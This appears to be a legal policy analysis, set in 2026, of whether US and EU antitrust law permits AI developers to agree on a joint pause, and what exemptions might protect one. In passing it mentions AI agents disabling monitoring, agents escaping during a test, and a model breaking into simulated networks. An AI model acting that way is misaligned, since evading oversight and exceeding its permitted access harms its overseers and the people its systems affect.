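The claim that a pause restricts output is strong but not certain. Developers that stop training new models can go on selling the old ones. They might even sell more, because much of the computing equipment used for training can also serve customers. If "output" means the number of chatbot answers or subscriptions sold, a pause might not reduce it.

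A joint pause would slow the improvement of AI products, and antitrust enforcers have long treated the speed of improvement as a form of competition. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four big American car makers and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting this, so no court decided whether the per se rule or the rule of reason applied. Judges have much less experience with agreements to slow innovation than with agreements to make fewer goods, so AI developers have some room to argue for the rule of reason. Even under that rule, they would have to justify the harm to competition.

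The antitrust risk also depends on the form of the limit. Holland & Knight distinguish several versions of the coordination that Amodei proposes. One is a checkpoint, where a model that shows a certain hacking ability must meet specified alignment requirements before its developer can continue. Others would cap the computing power used for training, or limit the use of AI to improve AI. A checkpoint resembles a product safety standard, because a developer that meets it may proceed as fast as it likes. A cap on computing power would be much harder to distinguish from a production quota, because it restricts each company however safe its product is.

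### Whether a pause can be part of a larger project

The ancillary restraints doctrine offers the most promising defense, provided that the companies also collaborate on something other than the pause. Suppose three developers pool their unreleased models and internal data to find out why agents disable monitoring. They might reasonably promise not to use or extend the affected models until the research was finished, so that none could get ahead by using what it had learned from the others' most advanced work. The promise would make the joint research possible, so a court could judge both under the rule of reason.

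The hardest part of defending a joint pause is showing that it is necessary for safety cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without pausing anything, and a plaintiff would cite that exercise to argue that such cooperation does not require a halt. The companies could answer that they had tested only released models, and that nobody would share an unreleased one on the same terms. That answer is plausible, but it would justify pausing only the shared models, and only while the project lasted.

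The ancillary restraints doctrine would not easily cover an industrywide slowdown. Amodei's proposal aims to gain time for alignment research in general, so the slowdown would be the agreement's main purpose and the shared research would support it. Companies cannot make a restriction ancillary by adding a small research program to it. Holland & Knight similarly contrasts "we will collectively slow capability development" with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research and set timelines independently. A court would see the second agreement very differently, but it contains no pause.

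### Whether safety counts as a justification

*Professional Engineers* is the main obstacle. The society's argument about bridges is nearly the same as the developers' argument about AI models. Both hold that competition rewards speed and low cost, that careless work can kill people, and that professionals know the danger best. Felstead thinks courts are unlikely to accept that competition itself is too dangerous for a particular industry. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court applied the per se rule even though many people thought the lawyers' cause was just.

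The developers could argue that safety is a feature of the product. Customers want agents that do not attack other companies, but they can't judge a model's safety before they buy it, so a careful developer may lose business to a careless one. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999). Dentists had restricted one another's advertising, and the Court thought the limits might help patients, who find it hard to compare dental work, so it refused to condemn the rules after only a quick look. An agreement to publish comparable safety tests fits this argument well because it gives buyers information they lack. A pause fits less well because it removes a product.

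Felstead suggests that a court might look more favorably on monitored pauses triggered by evaluations because the risks of frontier AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. This argument is morally strong but legally weak, because courts applying the rule of reason mostly weigh benefits to competition in the market that the agreement affects. Preventing deaths in a pandemic or power cuts from a cyberattack does not benefit competition in the market for chatbot subscriptions. The engineers also argued that they were protecting the public from danger, and they lost.

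Developers might still be able to defend a pause that applied only to models that had failed a specified test and ended once they had fixed the fault. The engineers, by contrast, banned competitive bidding on every project, safe or unsafe, with no evidence about any particular design. With a narrower pause, the companies could claim to be keeping defective products off the market, which customers would also want. They would still have to explain why each could not withhold its own defective model without an agreement. Their answer would be that competition pushes them to release it, which is the kind of argument the Supreme Court rejected in *Professional Engineers*.

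Under current law, a general agreement among the leading developers to slow down would therefore probably be illegal. A short pause triggered by test results and attached to real joint research has a fair chance of being judged under the rule of reason, but whether it would survive that review is uncertain. This difference may matter less than it should to a company's top lawyer, because settling the question in court could take years. The developers would avoid these problems if a law required the pause, because obeying a legal duty is not a conspiracy.

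### The subscribers' lawsuit

The class action over "pacing" will test what counts as an agreement. The plaintiffs filed it in the federal court for the Northern District of California on September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. They live in Florida and California, according to *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). Huamani reported that the four named plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paid subscribers to those services nationwide.

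In their complaint, the plaintiffs date most of the coordination to September 12, the day Amodei published and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with him. They say it began to take shape in July, with the employees' statement about competitive pressure. They allege that progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce" harms consumers by reducing the value of their subscriptions.

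The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) adds that they accept requests to Congress, the White House or agencies for regulation or antitrust exemptions. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could kill everyone if powerful companies control its safety through private agreements. The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. This argument is close to the holding in *Professional Engineers*, and it is strong if the companies made such a deal.

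Whether they did is much less clear. In his September 12 post, which ETV Bharat reproduces, Altman agrees that "we need to pace the frontier" and adds that OpenAI had been discussing this internally for weeks. He promises to match only Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, and outside evaluators do not limit what a company may build or when it may sell it. A defense lawyer would call the rest an opinion that several chief executives share, and would point out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some work in July and August because of their own incidents.

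The July statement is weak evidence too, because the employees who signed it were asking the government to act. American law generally protects competitors who petition the government together, even for a policy that would reduce competition.

The plaintiffs' best reply is to cite *Interstate Circuit*, because Amodei publicly made a proposal that depended on wide acceptance and three rivals accepted it within hours. They can add that OpenAI's lobbyist has acknowledged safety talks with Anthropic and Google. Evidence from those private talks would matter more than the executives' posts, but the plaintiffs may not see it unless their complaint survives a motion to dismiss, which *Twombly* makes difficult for a case that relies mainly on public statements.

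The plaintiffs would also have to prove a loss. A subscriber pays for the model available now, and it would be hard to show which better model would have arrived earlier without the alleged deal. They could more easily prove an explicit delay, for example with an email in which two companies agreed to postpone a launch until spring.

None of the four companies had commented by the day after the filing. SpaceXAI later tried to leave the joint case and use arbitration, a private process that companies often require in customer contracts. Koenig (2026) reported on October 27 that the plaintiffs opposed this (*AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By November 16 the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling did not decide whether there was an agreement.

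### The European rules

A pause among American companies would also have to comply with European law, because the EU's competition rules apply to foreign companies whose conduct affects trade in the EU. Hua and Belfield explain that Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is the counterpart of Section 1. A company that breaks it can face a fine of up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, as well as private lawsuits. They cite a £14 billion British suit against Mastercard, which the parties later settled for £200 million.

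Article 101 covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. The EU's highest court held in 2009 that one meeting at which competitors exchange sensitive information can be enough to establish a concerted practice, because the court presumes that companies that stay in the market use what they have learned. A developer that privately told its rivals its release date would therefore take a greater risk in Europe than in the United States, even if nobody replied.

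European law is more open to justifications. Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and does not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. Hua and Belfield examined 14 forms of cooperation on AI and concluded that they should not raise serious competition concerns if companies structure them carefully. That seems right for sharing information about incidents or setting standards, but it is optimistic for a pause that includes every leading developer. Such a pause may fail the last condition unless it has exceptions, and those exceptions may make it ineffective.

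The closest European precedent is the car emissions decision of July 2021. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, had held regular technical meetings about a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. Using more fluid removes more harmful nitrogen oxides but requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014, the companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and reached a common understanding of how much fluid an average car would use. Each company therefore knew that the others would not try to clean exhaust much better than the law required.

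The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. This was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel only for restricting technical development, with no price fixing or market sharing. It reduced the fines for that reason, so companies that do the same in future are unlikely to get the discount.

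The Commission also told the car makers which parts of their cooperation were lawful. They could standardize the opening through which drivers fill the tank, discuss quality standards for the fluid, and jointly develop software to control the dose. But they could not agree on how well each would use the technology. This suggests that Europe would let AI developers work together on safety tests and monitoring tools, but not agree to limit how good their monitoring gets.

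Developers who want a pause would object that the car makers conspired to do less for the public, whereas their own agreement would benefit it. A 1999 decision supports them. The Commission exempted an agreement among washing machine manufacturers to stop making or importing their least energy-efficient models. The agreement reduced choice and removed some of the cheapest machines, but the Commission found that owners would recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills. It also counted the benefit to society from less pollution, which it estimated at more than seven times the extra purchase cost.

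A pause combines features of both cases. If developers agree not to release a model until it passes a safety test, they are removing the worst products, as the washing machine makers did. If they agree not to train any model beyond a certain capability, they are limiting how good the best product can be, as the car makers did. The developers would have to show why they needed the capability limit to keep unsafe models off the market, and the Commission could ask for figures. The washing machine makers could calculate electricity savings from known consumption data, but nobody has a way to calculate how much a six-month pause would reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

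## Exemptions, safe harbors and other legal protection

In September 2026, according to Miller (2026), Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing labs could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. People in this debate use "waiver", "exemption" and "safe harbor" almost interchangeably. The protection ranges in strength from a statute that makes an agreement lawful to a letter in which one agency says it does not currently plan to sue.

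### Joint research and testing

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) in 1984 to encourage joint research, and extended it to joint production in 1993. The *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (U.S. Congress, 1993) defines a joint venture to include experiments, prototype testing, and the collection, exchange and analysis of research information. A program in which developers test one another's unreleased models should qualify.

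Federal and state courts must judge such a venture under the rule of reason rather than treat it as illegal per se. If the companies also notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, a plaintiff who later wins a suit can recover only the actual loss, plus interest and legal fees. For the 20 million subscribers in the earlier example, that would cut the award from $720 million to about $240 million. This limit on damages takes effect when the government publishes a notice naming the companies, or 30 days after the filing if it has not published one. The agencies can still sue the companies but cannot revoke the protection.

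The Act does not protect agreements that restrict production outside the venture. It protects limits on the members' other research only if they are reasonably necessary to stop members from misusing one another's confidential information. Three developers that opened their unreleased models to one another could probably promise not to copy what they saw, but a promise to stop training similar models of their own would go much further than protecting confidential information.

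Since 2004 the Act has also protected organizations that write voluntary technical standards, if they are open, balance the interests involved and hear appeals. Their list of excluded conduct is shorter, covering price fixing, dividing up a market and needless exchanges of commercial information, but not limits on output. A standards body could therefore write a rule that developers should stop training any model that fails a certain test. If the rule counted as a technical standard, a court would judge the body's conduct under the rule of reason. The body might be fairly safe in writing the rule, but the protection does not cover the companies that take part, so developers that agreed to follow the rule would run the usual risk.

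### Cyber threat information

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 creates a true exemption from antitrust law. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* section allows companies to exchange technical information about cyber threats and defenses, or help one another prevent, investigate or limit a threat, without violating antitrust law. They need no permission, but they must remove personal details they know to be irrelevant. The Code's *Definitions* section extends the exemption to state antitrust laws consistent with the federal ones. Its *Protection from liability* section requires courts to promptly dismiss lawsuits over sharing that follows the Act's rules.

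The Act covers information such as software flaws, ways of defeating security controls, and traces that identify an attack. If Hugging Face had sent its attackers' traces to every frontier developer in July, the message would have qualified. A finding that a model can help design a pathogen would not qualify, because it doesn't concern computer security. A high score on a hacking test is harder to classify, because it describes what a model could do rather than a particular threat. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees some merit in the argument that safety research already fits the Act, but still recommends adding an express AI provision or passing a separate law.

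The *Construction and preemption* section of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act does not protect price fixing, boycotts or the exchange of "information regarding future competitive planning". If a developer tells its rivals about a software flaw and mentions in the same email that it has postponed its launch, the Act protects only the disclosure of the flaw.

The exemption was in force in late November 2026, but only until December 11. Congress originally gave the Act ten years, to September 30, 2025. It lapsed briefly during that autumn's government shutdown (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*), and *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports two lapses in all. The current extension comes from a stopgap measure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing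 law through defense authorization*).

The House has passed a defense bill that would extend the Act through 2035. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported in early November that the Senate had not begun to debate its version, after a vote to start failed in July. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Homeland Security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech. If the Act lapses again, its protections will still cover information that companies shared before the lapse, but not new messages.

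The April 2014 joint policy statement from the Justice Department and the FTC does not depend on the Act, so it would survive a lapse. In it, the agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, such guidance controls only the agencies' own enforcement decisions, though courts may find it persuasive in private and state cases. The statement also does not necessarily settle questions about the pace of AI development, output, capabilities or release dates, according to the same analysis.

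### Assurances from the enforcement agencies

From 2000 to 2024, general guidelines explained how the two agencies would treat collaborations between competitors. Their main safe harbor covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 percent of each affected market. In a comment to the agencies, the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank that favors light regulation, says the safe harbor never applied to agreements that were illegal per se, agreements the agencies would challenge without a detailed market study, or collaborations that amounted to mergers.

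The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without a replacement, and in 2026 they asked for public comments on new ones. ICLE wants the new guidelines to restore the 20 percent limit and add a 25 percent limit for research. Neither limit would help much with AI safety, because cooperation there matters most among the developers with the largest market shares. A pause could also still fall under the exclusion for per se violations.

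Before acting on a specific plan, a company can describe it to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge the plan. The department normally publishes the request along with its answer. It remains free to sue later, but by long practice it has not brought criminal charges against companies that disclosed everything in their request.

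Lent and Schwartz (2026) report in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* that the department relaunched the program on July 8, 2026, with an "open invitation" to companies. On August 5 it withdrew a letter it had given in 1987 to Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote their shares. The risk that the department will withdraw a business review letter after almost four decades matters less to a developer planning a 60-day pause. But customers generally have four years to bring an antitrust claim, and the letter would not stop them at any point.

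Speed is a larger problem. In 1992 the department announced a faster procedure for joint ventures and information exchanges, under which it aimed to answer 60 to 90 days after receiving all the documents. In March 2020 both agencies promised to answer requests about the pandemic within seven days. A similar promise for AI safety would require little of the agencies. One of the antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust: The Bounds of Safety Cooperation* (2026) asked for "prompt (!) responses" to such requests.

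The FTC's equivalent is the advisory opinion. If the commissioners issue it themselves, the FTC may not proceed against a company that gave it all the facts, relied on the opinion in good faith, and promptly stopped the conduct if the FTC withdrew the opinion. This is a firmer commitment than the Justice Department makes. FTC staff answer most requests, however, and their opinions do not bind the commissioners. Neither agency's answer binds the other.

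### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or approval of an agreement gives no antitrust immunity unless Congress has authorized it. Oil companies in that case had bought up surplus gasoline to support its price and argued that federal officials had gone along with the plan. The meetings promised in the White House accord would therefore not by themselves protect the signatories.

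Congress did authorize such approval in the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry. Under the current section 708, the president may invite companies to write a voluntary agreement after finding conditions that may pose "a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". A company that follows an approved agreement has a defense against civil and criminal antitrust cases under federal and state law.

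Congress narrowed this protection in 1975 by replacing outright immunity with a defense (Congressional Research Service, *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act*, 2020). Plaintiffs can still sue, and the company has to prove that it followed the rules. The company loses the defense if the plaintiff shows that it acted in order to break antitrust law. The defense probably does not cover state consumer protection claims, so subscribers might challenge the same pause as an unfair business practice.

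A government official chairs the meetings where the companies draft the agreement. Each meeting requires at least seven days' public notice and a full transcript. The official in charge must certify that the agreement is necessary, and the attorney general must find in writing that no option less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. The agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it. Officials can end it at any time, and the defense does not cover anything the companies do afterward.

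This process takes time even in an emergency. President Trump delegated the power for the pandemic on March 27, 2020. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) published a draft agreement on medical supplies 53 days later, and the attorney general still had to approve it. The law has a shorter procedure for events that damage or destroy critical infrastructure, but a warning is supposed to come before the damage.

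Section 708 does not rule out an agreement to produce less, but its history suggests a focus on increasing supply. FEMA's rules, *Voluntary Agreements Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950* (eCFR, 1981), describe the aims as "developing preparedness programs and expanding productive capacity and supply". The FTC describes the agreements as a way to solve production and distribution problems, and gives the example of making ships available to the military.

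A pause would have to be justified as preparedness, for instance because it gives utilities time to repair their software before anyone trains a stronger hacking model. The argument is reasonable because the Act's definition of national defense includes preparing for national emergencies, but a court would have little precedent to guide it. The authority is at least stable, since the Congressional Research Service (2026) lists section 708 among the few provisions that do not expire when Congress fails to renew the rest of the Act.

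### Laws that order a pause

Developers that stop because the law requires it need no exemption, but this protection covers only what the law requires. If the government suspended certain training for 45 days and the developers agreed among themselves to wait 60, the extra 15 days would result from an ordinary agreement between competitors.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend dangerous AI systems. Tam notes in *United States*, a summary of frontier AI rules from late November, that proposals for such suspensions have not become law. A pause statute could copy Section 707 of the Defense Production Act, which protects companies from damages for obeying an order under the Act even if a court later finds the order invalid. However, the president would have trouble using the Act's main powers to stop a training run, because they concern prioritizing government contracts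 and allocating materials, services and facilities.

A state could order a pause too. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a California program that restricted how many raisins growers could sell, because the Sherman Act does not prohibit restraints that a state imposes. Under later cases, the state must have a clear policy and actively supervise any restraint that private companies carry out. California could therefore protect developers from antitrust liability by ordering a pause and monitoring it, but not by simply allowing them to agree on one.

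### European and British routes

The EU exempts whole classes of agreements by regulation. Its exemption for joint research, in force in its current form since July 2023, covers competitors with a combined market share of up to 25 percent and continues for two years if their share later rises above that limit. National courts must apply the exemption, so it protects against private lawsuits, which American guidelines never did. But it does not cover agreements that limit output, and the combined share of several leading AI developers may exceed 25 percent.

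Companies outside the exemption can judge for themselves whether they meet the conditions of Article 101(3), or ask the Commission for an informal guidance letter on a new question, which does not bind national courts. The Commission can move quickly, as it did in April 2020 when it sent a comfort letter to generic drug makers that were cooperating to prevent shortages in hospitals. It can also formally decide, in the public interest, that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement. That decision would bind national courts, but the Commission has hardly used this power since it took effect in 2004.

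Britain has a similar exemption for joint research. Its competition regulator also gives informal advice on environmental agreements, under a scheme designed for climate cooperation, not AI safety. Under the Competition Act 1998, a minister can go much further and exclude agreements from the ban on anticompetitive cooperation for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". In March 2020 the government did this for supermarkets, which wanted to share information about stock and coordinate opening hours. The order took effect within weeks, and the government backdated it to March 1. Such an order may be the quickest existing way to make a pause lawful, but it would not affect a lawsuit in California or an investigation in Brussels.

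### The instruments compared

| Instrument | What it covers | Whom it binds | How fast | How it ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NCRPA | Joint research and testing, without limits on members' other work | Courts, in federal, state and private cases; limits damages but does not prevent lawsuits | Rule of reason at once; lower damages within 30 days of filing | Congress changes the law |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Technical information about cyber threats, and help against them | Agencies, states, private plaintiffs and courts | At once | December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it |
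| 2014 policy statement | Technical information about cyber threats | Justice Department and FTC, as a matter of policy | At once | The agencies withdraw it |
| 2000 collaboration guidelines | Collaborations with up to 20 percent of a market | Nobody now | Not available | Withdrawn in December 2024 |
| Business review letter | The plan in the request | Justice Department, loosely | Usually months | The department withdraws it |
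| FTC advisory opinion | The plan in the request | FTC, more firmly if the commissioners issue it | Usually months | The FTC rescinds it |
| Section 708 agreement | Whatever officials approve for national defense | Courts, in federal and state antitrust cases; probably not in consumer protection cases | Months | After five years, or when officials end it |
| Law or order requiring a pause | Only what it requires | Everyone, if federal; a state's order needs state supervision | No federal law yet | When the order expires |
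| EU research exemption | Joint research below 25 percent, without output limits | EU and national authorities and courts | At once | The Commission withdraws or replaces it |
| EU guidance letter | The plan in the request | Commission, loosely | Weeks to months | The Commission changes its view |
| UK exclusion order | Agreements that a minister specifies | British regulators and courts | Days to weeks | The minister revokes it |

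### Three developers and a failed test

Suppose three American developers sign an agreement about a test of hacking ability. If a model fails, its developer will send the results to the other two within 24 hours, and all three will stop training similar models for 60 days.

| Instrument | Sending the results | The 60-day halt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NCRPA | Yes, as joint testing | No |
| 2015 Act | Partly: flaws and attack methods, while the Act is in force | No |
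| 2014 statement | Partly, and only against federal agencies | No |
| Business review letter or FTC opinion | Yes, if requested in advance, but only against the agency that gives it | Possible but unlikely, and no help against other plaintiffs |
| Section 708 agreement | Yes, if officials include it | Yes, if officials approve it and the courts accept the preparedness argument |
| Order under a new law | If the law requires it | Yes, for as long as the order lasts |

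The developers can protect the exchange of results fairly well if they prepare. They would set up a joint testing venture and notify the agencies when they sign. The lower damages would then be in place within a month. Suppose a later message reports that a model entered 14 of 20 simulated networks, lists the software flaws it used, and adds that the developer will postpone the model's release. The NCRPA should cover the score, and the 2015 Act should cover the flaws. Mentioning the delay is risky because neither law clearly covers it and the recipients do not need to know about it to test their own models. If the test had measured help with pathogens instead of hacking, the NCRPA would still apply, but the 2015 Act would not.

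Neither protection covers the halt. If the halt cost 20 million subscribers $1 each a month for two months, they could claim $40 million, which a court would triple to $120 million even if the developers had filed their notice. A plaintiff could also argue that the testing and the halt were one scheme, and use the protected messages as evidence of the unprotected agreement to halt. To get a business review letter in time, the companies would have to request it before any model failed, because even the department's faster procedure could take longer than the pause.

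Section 708 is therefore the only existing American law that could protect the halt from federal, state and private antitrust claims. The developers and the government would have to finish the agreement in advance, including the test, the definition of a similar model and the 60-day limit. Once it was in force, the developers could hold a call on the day a model failed, because officials can close a meeting that deals with sensitive matters and publish the notice up to ten days afterward. A federal employee would have to attend, and the agencies and Congress would need notice. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would need a 45-day suspension and then a second one to cover the 60 days.

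### Objections to an exemption

Many antitrust specialists would dislike even the narrowest exemption. The Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published a survey in November without naming the contributors, so it is more useful as a collection of arguments than as a measure of opinion. Almost none of the contributors wanted Congress to write an exemption for AI, though most saw some value in guidance from the agencies.

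Critics' most serious objection to an exemption is that companies have often used safety as a cover for collusion. Steel conduit makers, for example, packed a fire safety meeting to vote down plastic pipe. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the AI companies' request for an exemption a ruse. Some developers are sincere about the danger, but an exemption would also protect those that are not, and outsiders would find it hard to tell them apart.

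An exemption could also harm smaller rivals. The largest developers would probably write the test, and they could choose one that is expensive to run or that suits their own models. A company six months behind the leader would stay six months behind for as long as the halt lasted, and a company outside the agreement might never receive the warnings.

Exemptions tend to remain after the reasons for them have gone. The United States first exempted agreements between ocean shipping lines from antitrust law in 1916, and shipping lines still have an exemption. The EU's exemption for shipping alliances had an expiry date, and the EU let it end in April 2024 after a review. This suggests that officials reconsider an exemption when a deadline forces them to.

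One of the Chamber's respondents prefers guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a statute. That is a good reason to use guidance for sharing test results, which is probably lawful already, so companies mainly need reassurance, but a weak reason to use it for a halt, because guidance cannot make an unlawful agreement lawful. The same respondent doubts that agencies may weigh safety against harm to competition at all after *Professional Engineers*. If that is right, only Congress can make that trade-off, and an agreed pause would require a carefully limited statute.

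### Limits on an exemption

Felstead would amend the NCRPA to allow output restrictions that companies can show are linked to reducing risk. Only specific events, such as the discovery of a new vulnerability or dangerous capability, would trigger the restrictions, and the process would be transparent, time-limited and open to review. He doesn't say who would decide whether such an event had occurred. An outside tester should decide, because a leading developer could otherwise claim to have found a danger in order to stop a rival from overtaking it.

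The 2015 Act has a strict expiry date, and companies cannot rely on a law that Congress renews for a few months at a time. Section 708 is a better model because the legal authority is permanent, but each agreement ends after five years unless officials justify it again. An AI exemption could follow that model and also end each halt after a fixed period, such as 60 days, unless the tester found that the danger remained.

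Companies find it harder to discuss prices or customers when government officials are present, and section 708 also requires transcripts that the antitrust agencies can read. But government involvement also gives an administration power over the companies, because officials who can end the protection at any moment can threaten to do so for unrelated reasons. Requiring officials to publish their reasons for ending it, and letting a court review an early termination, would reduce that risk.

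The rules for section 708 agreements also require participants to be reasonably representative of their industry. An AI exemption should let any developer join, receive the warnings and use the test at cost. It should not make a company stop if its models are still far from the dangerous ability, since that would protect the leaders without reducing the risk.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a different condition for a safe harbor. Labs would commit to regularly releasing capable models whose weights anyone can download, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. This would give smaller companies something valuable in return for the leaders' cooperation. But nobody can recall a model after its weights are public, so a missed danger would be permanent, and a fixed schedule would put pressure on the evaluators to approve each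 release. Open access to the warnings and safety tests would help smaller rivals without that risk.

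## How regulators answered the requests of 2026

### What the companies asked for

The waiver that Amodei requested in September was narrower than his plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for frontier companies in democratic countries to coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". He conceded that some of this would be "legally challenging" and need government support. Yet he asked the US government only for a waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express. That would let rival executives discuss how fast to develop AI, but it would not clearly protect any limit they agreed on.

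Other companies may not have wanted the same thing. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes Altman, Musk and Hassabis as endorsing "variations" of the idea. Three days after the essay, OpenAI's lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company's talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver. He compared them with safety cooperation among airlines, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story. The talks seemed to concern safety work and not an agreement to slow down, so it is unclear from his statement whether OpenAI would want protection for a slowdown.

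By October some companies were asking for much more. Koenig (2026) reported on October 7 in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had meanwhile proposed a more limited bill that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, citing Bloomberg, calls it a narrow carveout.

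| Proposal | What it would protect | Would it cover a joint slowdown? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banks–Schiff bill | Sharing information about listed dangers | No |
| Amodei's September waiver | Some safety conversations between rivals | The talks, but not clearly the agreement |
| Exemption that companies reportedly sought by October | A coordinated slowdown | Yes |

All three go beyond what Anthropic requested in 2023. The company asked the Commerce Department only for guidance on which safety coordination current antitrust law permits, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, noted in a submission to the antitrust agencies.

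In November Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their successors), and pacing the frontier. He still opposed stopping development, which he called "infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that Anthropic had begun to follow parts of the framework voluntarily.

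Companies would not need an antitrust waiver to obey a law limiting the pace of AI development. Such a law would also move the hardest decision, how fast development should go, from the companies to Congress or an agency.

### The FTC and the Justice Department

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, responded on September 15 at Georgetown University. He did not name Anthropic, and he said that he was giving his personal opinion and that the president would set the government's AI policy. He objected to companies asking for "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption" at the same time. He said they wanted barriers to protect them from challengers and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes a shorter version: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging."

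The argument depends on combining regulation with an antitrust exemption. A rule that requires expensive audits costs a large developer little but may keep a new one out, and an exemption would then let the large developers stop competing with one another. The state laws fine only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the FRONTIER Act would send outside assessors to perhaps five companies, so neither does much to keep newcomers out. Anthropic proposed a system modeled on aviation, in which the government could block a release. Ferguson's worry fits that system better, if it also applied to small developers.

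Ferguson's remarks are not binding, and a company cannot learn from them how the FTC would treat a warning about a dangerous model. He did not say that sharing such a warning would be illegal.

Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, who also runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming two days later in New York. He said the administration was considering updating the 2014 policy statement on sharing cyber threat information so that it would address threats from AI. Anyone at a frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting", he said, but nobody had asked for one. He expected existing antitrust law to accommodate coordination on safety.

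Woodward was offering guidance on an activity that the agencies already considered mostly lawful. In the remarks that Perfil and Mondaq report, he promised nothing about the pace of development or release dates. His complaint that nobody had called is still a fair criticism of the companies. Amodei had said publicly that antitrust law stood in the way, and five days later the official who enforced much of it had heard from no one. If Koenig's account is right, at least some companies approached regulators within the next three weeks, though they may have gone to the FTC instead.

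Neither agency could have granted the whole request. Mondaq's analysis compares the request with a January 2025 FTC statement on workers who organize. The commission could interpret the labor exemption generously because Congress had already written one, but Congress has written no exemption for AI developers that slow down together. Support from an official also does not prevent private lawsuits. Subscribers filed their class action the day after Woodward spoke.

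### Former enforcers

Two leading antitrust officials from the Biden administration also rejected an exemption. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, wrote on September 14 that existing law could deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products" and contained no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division, said on a podcast published September 19 that AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to deliver safe products. He argued that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it.

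Khan argues that careful companies don't need a pact because the law can punish each careless one separately. California's suit against OpenAI partly supports her, since the state is using old consumer protection and nuisance laws against a company whose agents escaped during a test. But the state sued four months after the attack, and a penalty imposed afterward is a weak deterrent if the harm could exceed the company's assets.

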